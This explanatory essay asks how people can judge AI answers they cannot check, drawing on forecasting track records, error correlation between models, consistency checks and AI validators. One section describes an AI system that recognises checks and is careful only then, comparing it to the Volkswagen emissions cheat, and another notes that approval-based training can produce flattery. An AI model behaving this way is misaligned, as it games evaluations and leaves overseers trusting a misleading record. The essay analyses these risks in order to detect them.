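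The forecasts also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, but for only 13 named storms. A model that misjudges the winds steering a storm will probably make a similar mistake six hours later, so two forecasts for one storm aren't two independent tests. The 2026 season had 10 named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). Applying the rule for 300 independent answers to 300 good forecasts of 30 storms would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

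A record on one measure can also miss something users need. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its forecasts jumped around while the official ones moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island may prefer a steadier forecast with a slightly larger average error, and the center gives up some accuracy to provide one.

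The National Hurricane Center tests AI models before relying on them. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes 2025 as a season of experimentation that began with thorough verification alongside the center's partners. In 2026, the center added DeepMind's model to some of its combined forecasts. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, said in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists are more important than ever, because individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next and don't use live aircraft and satellite data. He may be right about storm strength and sudden changes. But the specialists' track forecasts four or five days ahead were worse on average than DeepMind's, even though the specialists could see DeepMind's forecasts, so the record favours giving the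 model more weight on tracks that far ahead.

### Forecasts about politics, markets and everything else

Questions about world events vary much more than storms do. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems estimate the probabilities of events that have not yet happened. Half of the questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where the current crowd forecast or market price serves as a probability. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting tournaments.

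In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

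A bigger caveat is that the superforecasters, who made their predictions in July 2024, answered none of the same questions as the newest AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to compare them, but acknowledges that this extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. This objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services.

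AI systems may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench shows them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, calculated how well a pure copier would score. On ForecastBench's scale, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, submitting the displayed price unchanged would score about 71. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. ForecastBench's own test models scored about 68 when shown the price and 51.5 without it.

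Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After correcting for the number of tests, none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market on tests without that correction. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for them because other people had already singled them out. This is a good defence for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but a weaker one for Cassi, which people singled out because it was doing well on much the same questions.

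For someone with an uncheckable question, the important result is the drop from 68 to 51.5. If a system scores well because it is given market prices, its score is little evidence of how it would do on a question with no market, and most uncheckable questions have none. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved, so their record has similar limits.

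Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant, though four professionals still ranked above every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

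The best AI systems are now roughly as good as expert forecasters on short-range questions, but there is no such evidence for longer-range ones. The spring questions in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* were all about events between January and May, and the report gives the number of vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter as a typical example. A record on ten-year forecasts would take ten years to build, and by then people would be using different systems.

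A new system can be tested quickly on old questions whose answers are already known, but it may have seen the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers acknowledged that about 1.65% of its search results contained leaked information. They also tested it on 64 live questions, too few to distinguish it from the market. Early results on live questions can mislead too. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that three had dropped below them by April, as more questions resolved.

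### How a novice can choose between experts

In his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge a subject directly could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Track records are one of the five kinds of evidence he discussed. People are in the novice's position when two AI systems give different answers that no one can check, or when a system disagrees with a human specialist.

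A novice listening to two experts argue may notice that one answers every objection while the other avoids them, even without understanding the evidence. Goldman called this indirect support for trusting the first expert, and he warned that a quick, smooth reply may reflect a debating style rather than knowledge. The warning applies strongly to language models, because they reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong.

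Goldman also considered whether other experts agree. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes add no evidence for the guru's opinion, because they would agree even if it were false. Copies of one AI model are much like these followers. Different models can also share mistakes, because they learn from similar data.

Novices can rely on people who assess experts, for example by asking whether a doctor has a licence. For AI systems, the nearest equivalents are benchmark scores and outside evaluations. An exam for doctors is useful partly because people who pass usually have other abilities that it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or confused. A language model may pass without having those abilities. A credential can also become outdated without notice when a developer updates a model. Lowry mentions a comparison by the weather company HurriLab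 in which every current version of DeepMind's model did about equally well on Isaias. Such a comparison could justify judging a new version by an older version's record, though this one covers only one storm.

Goldman's next source of evidence is interests and biases. An AI system's developer may profit from a particular answer, and training on users' approval can push the system toward telling people what they want to hear. Novices can often find out who funds a scientist, but outsiders rarely know how a company trained its model. An easy way to look for flattery is to compare the model's answers to users who express opposite opinions, although this won't reveal a bias that affects both answers.

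Track records come last on the list, and Goldman thought they might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can sometimes check whether an expert's past claims were right, even if they couldn't judge those claims when the expert made them. Someone ignorant of astronomy can't evaluate a prediction of an eclipse on a certain date, but can go outside on that date and look. People can collect this evidence much faster about AI systems than about human experts, since they can ask a system thousands of questions in an afternoon. Track record is the criterion on which AI systems do best, as long as the questions resemble the one that matters. An astronomer who has predicted 50 eclipses deserves trust about the next one, because the same theory of orbits produces every prediction, but that record is no reason to trust the astronomer about a tax reform.

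### What if the system can tell which answers people will check?

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests. The cars met the limits during the tests but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have made the cars' record longer without revealing the problem.

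An AI system could build up a misleading record in the same way. If it always recognises a check and is careful only then, it will pass 300 checks, just as a system that is always careful would. The likelihood ratio for these two systems is 1, so the 300 passes are no evidence about how the system behaves when it isn't being checked. This behaviour can arise without any plan to deceive, because training that rewards only checked answers does not reinforce care with the rest if the system can tell them apart.

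If a system sometimes fails to recognise that it is being checked, its wrong answers are easier to catch, but perhaps not easy enough. Suppose it fails to recognise one check in ten. If it gave a wrong answer every time it thought nobody would check, 300 checks would almost certainly expose it, because about 30 of the answers would be wrong. If it gave a wrong answer on only 1% of those occasions, the 300 checks would have a 74% chance of finding no wrong answers.

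People can make checks harder to recognise by choosing at random, after the system has answered, which answers to examine. This works for the million PDF files but not for famous open problems, because a system with knowledge of mathematics can identify those as unsolved. Questions with secret answers, like those in CASP and in the biologists' test of Co-Scientist, are more useful for such problems. A system that can't distinguish these questions from open ones has to treat both the same way, so its record on the questions with secret answers is some evidence about its answers to the open ones.

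### Can a system be never wrong and trusted to be so?

No finite record can show that a system is never wrong, but a long record or a theoretical argument might lead people to assume it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that, under strict definitions, a system that is never wrong and that people assume is never wrong cannot match human reasoning on every task.

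The main task is to decide whether a computer program is well-behaved, meaning that it eventually stops on every input. A system may answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". The system is accurate if it is always right when it gives either of the first two answers. A group of people trusts it if they all assume that it is accurate, whatever their reasons. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each case for which a person can prove the answer.

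The proof constructs a program G that A can't judge. G takes as input another program P and a log that supposedly records A's complete working on P.

1. If the log is genuine and ends with A calling P well-behaved, G runs P on this same input, waits for the result and returns something different.
2. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because G runs P only when A has classified P as well-behaved, which means P stops. People who trust A can therefore prove in a few lines that G is well-behaved.

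An accurate A cannot call G well-behaved. If it did, there would be a genuine log of that answer, and someone could give G its own code and the log as input. G would then have to run itself on the same input and return something different from its own result. No program can do that, so G would never finish, and A would have been wrong. An accurate A therefore has to answer "don't know", even though people who trust it can settle the question.

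The theorem covers any system that runs as a program, including one that makes random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning and to finding routes through networks. Training A to recognise G produces a new system with its own version of G, so the theorem still applies. The argument closely follows Gödel's incompleteness proof and Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it stops.

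The theorem supports only a limited conclusion about people. People's proof that G stops assumes that A is accurate. If it isn't, they may have proved something false. A could also say, without contradiction, "if I am accurate, G is well-behaved". It only cannot assert the conclusion outright. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose used Gödel's work to argue that human minds surpass any machine, and critics replied that people can't be sure their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people are better reasoners overall, and they acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

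They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, but it requires the system to be calibrated to within 25 percentage points on every program. A calibrated record, like Ben's record on rain, is an average over many forecasts and guarantees nothing about any particular one. The theorem does not cover a system that people trust because it got 300 of 300 questions right but still expect to be wrong now and then. The proof does not rule out such a system solving every problem that people can solve.

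## What does agreement between AI systems show?

Someone who can't check an AI system's answer can ask other systems the same question and see whether they agree. An answer they share is probably right if the systems tend to make different mistakes, but their agreement adds no evidence if they all learned the same mistake from the same source.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose three systems answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.8% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and all three are right on 51.2% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A unanimous answer is therefore right about 98% of the time.

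Now suppose half of each system's errors come from a shared fault that makes all three wrong on the same 10% of questions. On the other 90%, each system errs independently about 11% of the time, which brings its total error rate back to 20%. All three are now wrong together on about 10% of the questions and right together on about 63%, so a unanimous answer is right only about 86% of the time, not much better than the 80% for a single system. Adding more systems with the same fault can't fix this, because a majority vote would still be wrong on at least 10% of the questions.

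Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Two people who misremember a phone number rarely come up with the same wrong number, but two people who are wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree. Let *p* be the chance that each of two systems is right, and *c* the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If each system's errors are independent of the other's, then:

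$$\text{chance that a shared answer is right} = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2\,c}$$

On hard questions that each system gets right only 20% of the time, the result depends almost entirely on *c*.

| Possible wrong answers | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4% | 64% | 6% |
| 100, all equally tempting | 4% | 0.6% | 86% |
| 100, but one attracts half of all errors | 4% | 16% | 20% |

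In the last row, agreement leaves the chance of a right answer unchanged at 20%, because a single tempting mistake cancels the advantage of having 100 possible wrong answers.

Models often repeat the same wrong answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) looked at the answers models gave to different versions of a question that had the same meaning. When a model's most common answer was wrong, it typically made up two-thirds to three-quarters of the model's wrong answers to that question.

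*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how often a whole panel of models from different developers agreed on a wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, though 60 problems are too few to rule out a rate of 5%. It happened on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test that mostly offers ten options. Shared misconceptions, or mistakes in the answer key, seem a likelier explanation for the MMLU-Pro result than Liu's, which is that having ten options makes models more likely to choose the same wrong answer. More options should make that less likely. If three wrong models each picked at random from nine wrong options, they would all agree only once in 81 times.

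### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. This works well if the versions fail on different inputs.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 programs for a simulated anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, then ran on a million more. Even the worst program succeeded on 99% of those. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.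 On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The students made the same mistakes without copying each other, because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way.

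Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that the critics had described it incorrectly. They had tested only one small program, and they thought the method might still help, but less than the theory of independent failures predicted.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. It used the same specification and collected 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115.

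The most common fault concerned the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 tests, while the average group of three failed 131. The worst program failed 10,469 and the worst group only 419, because two good programs can outvote a bad one. Voting can't correct a fault that two of the three programs share.

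### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On one set of questions with four options, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another set, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, while random choice would give 13%. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

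Some of this agreement may come from the tests, because question writers often include a tempting wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model alone (90.5%). Identifying the best model requires questions with known answers.

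Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

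If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, they will agree on 82%. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

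Current models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ among *n* models into an effective number of independent ones:

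$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

By this formula, the three models provide about as much information as 1.4 independent models. Hossain and colleagues also ran five older, smaller models with two prompt styles each, for a total of ten judges. The average correlation between these judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

Agreement between the stronger models is more trustworthy than agreement between the weaker ones, even though the stronger models' errors are more correlated. Two models that are each right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, are wrong together on about 5% of these questions, and when they agree they are right about 95% of the time. Two models that are each right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20, are wrong together on about 16%, and when they agree they are right only about 75%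 of the time. Because the stronger models' errors are correlated, their agreement adds little to the 92% accuracy of one model alone. If their errors were independent, they would be right 99% of the time when they agreed.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reported an even higher correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 events that had already resolved, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concluded that the three models are in effect one oracle with some noise, and compared the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

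The calculation is misleading, though. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Every forecaster's error is therefore negative or zero when an event happens and positive or zero when it doesn't, which makes errors correlate even if the forecasters share no mistaken belief. Two people who each name a random number between 0% and 100% would have an error correlation of 0.75 on events that happen half the time. The comparison with human forecasters is useful only if it uses the same calculation for them.

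Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", on average by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

### How much agreement should people expect?

Suppose two students take a test without communicating. Half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each student gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each scores 50% overall, so a calculation based only on their scores predicts that they will be both right or both wrong on half the questions. The actual figure is 82%, because both do well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones. This counts as excess agreement only if the baseline ignores difficulty.

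Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to the studies by Kim and Goel and their colleagues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan added question difficulty to the baseline, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

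Jo and colleagues' second experiment complicates the objection. Nobody knows how difficult a question is in itself, so they estimated difficulty from how many models got it wrong. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models almost disappeared, because any mistake the models shared made the question look hard. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. Very similar models can therefore look independent when there are no different models to compare them with. In one of their two main datasets, Jo and colleagues could not determine how much real similarity there was. In the other, models clustered by developer and family, and the researchers concluded that some of the similarity was real.

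Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for question difficulty, which they estimated from the results of weaker models. The correlation between leading models stayed at about 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Difficulty therefore probably doesn't fully explain the correlation, although different questions may be hard for weak and strong models.

The choice of baseline matters less to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. If two systems often make the same mistake, their agreement is weak evidence whatever the reason. The students never communicated, yet they are both wrong on 41% of the test and on 81% of its hard half. Open problems are also hard, so the average rate of shared errors on an ordinary test may be far too low an estimate for them.

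Why AI systems share errors matters to anyone trying to reduce them. A system trained on different data may avoid a mistake that others learned from a common source, but may not avoid one that almost anybody would make on a hard question.

### Can people make the systems more independent?

The easiest precaution is to use different models instead of asking one model repeatedly. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote among 101 of its answers will choose that answer about 98% of the time. Liu compared the two approaches on 30 AIME problems, with 12 candidate solutions to each. Voting among one model's answers picked a correct solution to 11 problems. Agreement with a panel of different models picked a correct solution to 17, which were all the problems that had one among the candidates. On science questions, the improvement was too small to distinguish from luck.

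Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a more modest benefit for software. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was less than 30%. Using different models helped much more than using different languages or prompts.

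Choosing a model from a different company may not be enough to get an independent check. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. Goel and colleagues suspected that even a different internal design might not help much.

Mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the effective number on one dataset rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models also made more mistakes, and greater independence is useful only if the added models are accurate enough. On the same dataset, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On another dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did better, with 71% against 68%.

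A better method might select models whose errors are likely to differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used models' outputs to estimate how differently the models generate them. Pairs that differed more tended to have less correlated failures on all ten families of tests, even after the analysis controlled for ability and similarity of meaning. This could help people choose a panel of models, but it doesn't show that making a model more different would change its mistakes.

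Researchers have tried to train for diversity, but so far only within a single model. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) reduced the correlation between parallel parts of a model and cut its rate of made-up statements by 14.6% on average. Nobody appears to have shown that separate leading systems can be trained to err independently on questions humans can't check. Adding a different kind of check is usually a safer way to get independence, just as a proof checker written from scratch is more useful than one that copies the official kernel.

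### Checking one system against itself

A single system can also give answers that contradict each other. If it gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of surviving the first round, even someone who knows nothing about football can see that at least one figure is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. A person chooses a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers, such that whenever *P* holds for the questions, *Q* must hold for the true answers. A model *f* passes the check if its own answers obey the same rule:

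$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big)$$

In the football example, *P* is the claim that the first event can't happen without the second, and *Q* is the claim that the first probability can't be higher than the second. If the model's answers break *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't reveal which. The check also depends on a valid rule. A rule that two wordings of a question should get the same answer, for example, is invalid if the rewording changed the question's meaning.

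Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and its ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 cases. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero, because the move let White force checkmate. Large inconsistencies were rare, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random testing.

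They then asked two OpenAI models, both now long outdated, for forecasts. The table gives the share of cases in which the models broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| World records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
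| Probabilities that depend on each other obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did better on every rule, but only slightly on the most complicated one. When Fluri and colleagues prompted it to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%. Reducing one kind of inconsistency therefore didn't make the model more consistent in general.

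GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. Another model predicted whether cases involved human rights violations. Rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation. Lawyers might disagree about the right decision in any of these cases, but none would defend granting bail because a suspect had a worse criminal record.

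### Why consistent answers can still be false

Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one. Someone who confused Brazil with Argentina throughout could still give forecasts that obey every law of probability, because swapping the two names everywhere doesn't change how the answers relate to each other. If right answers always pass a check and wrong ones pass 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.25, while a failure shows that it is wrong.

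A model can learn a consistent falsehood as easily as the truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested whether small models preferred correct answers or answers that followed a single false rule. The models preferred the correct answer 47% of the time, no better than chance. But when the errors followed many different rules, the models preferred the correct answer to any one false alternative.

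Consistent behaviour by one AI agent doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, because the agent may be repeating the same mistake. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that, on hard ones, 52 of the 61 cases of consistent behaviour ended in an answer scored as wrong. This proportion exaggerates the problem, because the study defined hard tasks as those that models usually got wrong, and it attributed only about 70% of the 52 to real mistakes.

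Consistency can nevertheless help people compare forecasters before anyone knows what will happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a gambler could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most one dollar. In the paper's tests, forecasters that left less room for such profits tended to be more accurate, and for some of the ten consistency rules the correlation was above 0.9.

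Some of the rules are easy to pass. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The rules about conditional probabilities, some of which this forecaster would fail, were among the better indicators of accuracy.

The connection between consistency and accuracy weakened when Paleka and colleagues tried to use it to improve forecasts. They built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities until they satisfied certain consistency rules. It became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train language models to be consistent, because many failures are visible only when someone compares several answers. This training may well produce better models,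 but it would also make passing a consistency check weaker evidence that a model's answers are correct, unless developers keep some checks out of the training.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. People can measure now how consistent a system's forecasts are, and find out in 2028 whether the more consistent systems were also more accurate.

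## How well can AI reviewers screen answers for people?

Comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that they all share, but a reviewer who reads the reasoning might find it. There are too few experts to read everything that AI systems produce, so developers often give the job to other AI systems, called validators, which judge a proposed answer without access to the correct one. A validator that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if it rejects most of the wrong answers and keeps most of the right ones, because experts can then spend their time on what is left.

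*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) describes three common kinds of validator: a vote among several answers, a model that has learned to score answers, and a language model prompted to act as a judge. Voting works only if each answer can be reduced to something like a number or a yes or no. Because a proof can't be reduced this way, a validator has to read it.

### Unsolved questions from Stack Exchange

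In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites, on subjects from mathematics to mythology. They kept questions that were at least two years old and had attracted plenty of views and votes, used AI models to remove vague or easy ones, and had people make the final selection. Some of the 500 may have been unsolved only because nobody had tried hard.

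These questions have no known answers, so they couldn't show whether a validator was any good. Nie and colleagues therefore tested their validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with an answer key. Five AI models wrote the answers, 65 of which were right. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and some rows cover slightly fewer than 500 answers.

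| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once | 59 | 386 | 1.0 | 13% |
| o3, asked once | 51 | 195 | 1.8 | 21% |
| o3, five verdicts that must all be positive | 9 | 25 | 2.4 | 26% |
| o3, three-stage pipeline | 22 | 49 | 3.0 | 31% |
| The same pipeline, with both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro required to accept | 16 | 24 | 4.5 | 40% |

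Claude accepted 91% of the right answers and 89% of the wrong ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. In the pipeline, the model first guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question. It then looked for factual and logical errors, and finally judged whether the answer was correct. An answer had to pass each stage three times.

The strictest validator raised precision from 13% to 40%, but it rejected 49 of the 65 right answers. More checking didn't always help. When Nie and colleagues extended the o3 pipeline from three rounds to five, it accepted 16 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and the likelihood ratio fell to about 2.5.

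Nie and colleagues also found that as models became more capable, they improved faster at validating answers than at producing them. The model o3 answered only about 20% of the questions correctly, but 65% of its verdicts on other models' answers were correct. Such accuracy figures overstate the improvement in validation, because most of the answers were wrong and a validator can score well by rejecting them all. On the 500 answers in the table, doing so would have been correct 87% of the time, more often than the strictest validator (85%). Part of the improvement may therefore come from models rejecting more answers. The likelihood ratio isn't inflated in this way, and it still improved for a single simple prompt, from 1.1 with the smaller model o3-mini to 1.8 with o3.

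The simple validators were also biased. Gemini overrated its own answers, OpenAI's models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated everyone's. The o3 pipeline removed most of this bias. Rankings varied so much between validators that each of four models came first under at least one. Choosing a reviewer from a different developer should reduce favouritism, but models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes.

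Nie and colleagues then ran the o3 pipeline on AI answers to the 500 unsolved questions. It accepted at least one answer to 144 of them. People could check answers to 91 of these questions, and found correct answers to 10, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited references that didn't exist, which the validators missed because they weren't built to search the web. Showing that an answer is wrong is easier than showing that it is right, so the checked answers lean towards wrong ones and the true precision may be higher than 11%. It would be 7% if none of the unchecked questions had a correct answer and 44% if all of them did.

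### Looking for one mistake at a time

The models in that study are now old. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried a different approach for experts who can review only a few of the proofs they receive. A correct solution to an open problem is rare and valuable, so they limited the share of correct proofs a validator may reject, usually to 5%, and measured how many incorrect ones it could remove within that limit.

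The OSVerify system separates finding a possible mistake from deciding whether it matters. One model divides a proof in half, and each half in half again. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, with access to the full proof each time. A validator then judges each alleged error separately, 16 times, as imaginary, minor or fatal. The system rejects the proof if the validator judges any single error fatal in enough of those 16 verdicts.

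Judging a specific objection is easier than judging a whole proof. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b could tell correct research-level proofs from incorrect ones about 68% of the time, but it could tell whether an alleged error was fatal, rather than harmless or imaginary, about 90% of the time.

To see what this saves, suppose experts receive 1,000 research-level proofs, of which 50 are right. The table uses the error rates Nie and colleagues measured with the same model, assuming that screening keeps 95% of the right proofs.

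| Screening | Right proofs kept | Wrong proofs left to read | Proofs read per right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 20 |
| Vote among 16 verdicts on the whole proof | about 48 | 609 | 14 |
| OSVerify | about 48 | 399 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training for the validator | about 48 | 358 | 8.5 |

The best version cuts the amount people have to read by more than half, but most of the proofs it passes are still wrong. Its likelihood ratio is about 2.5, lower than the 4.5 of the strictest validator in the earlier study. However, it rejects one right answer in 20, while that validator rejected three in four.

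On problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, the trained version removed 90% of the wrong proofs within the same 5% limit. This figure probably overstates how well it detects mistakes. The right proofs were official solutions written by people and the wrong ones came from AI models, so the validator may have learned to recognise AI writing as well as mistakes. In all the tests, Nie and colleagues also chose the rejection cutoff after seeing the scores of the right proofs, whereas someone screening new proofs would have to choose it in advance.

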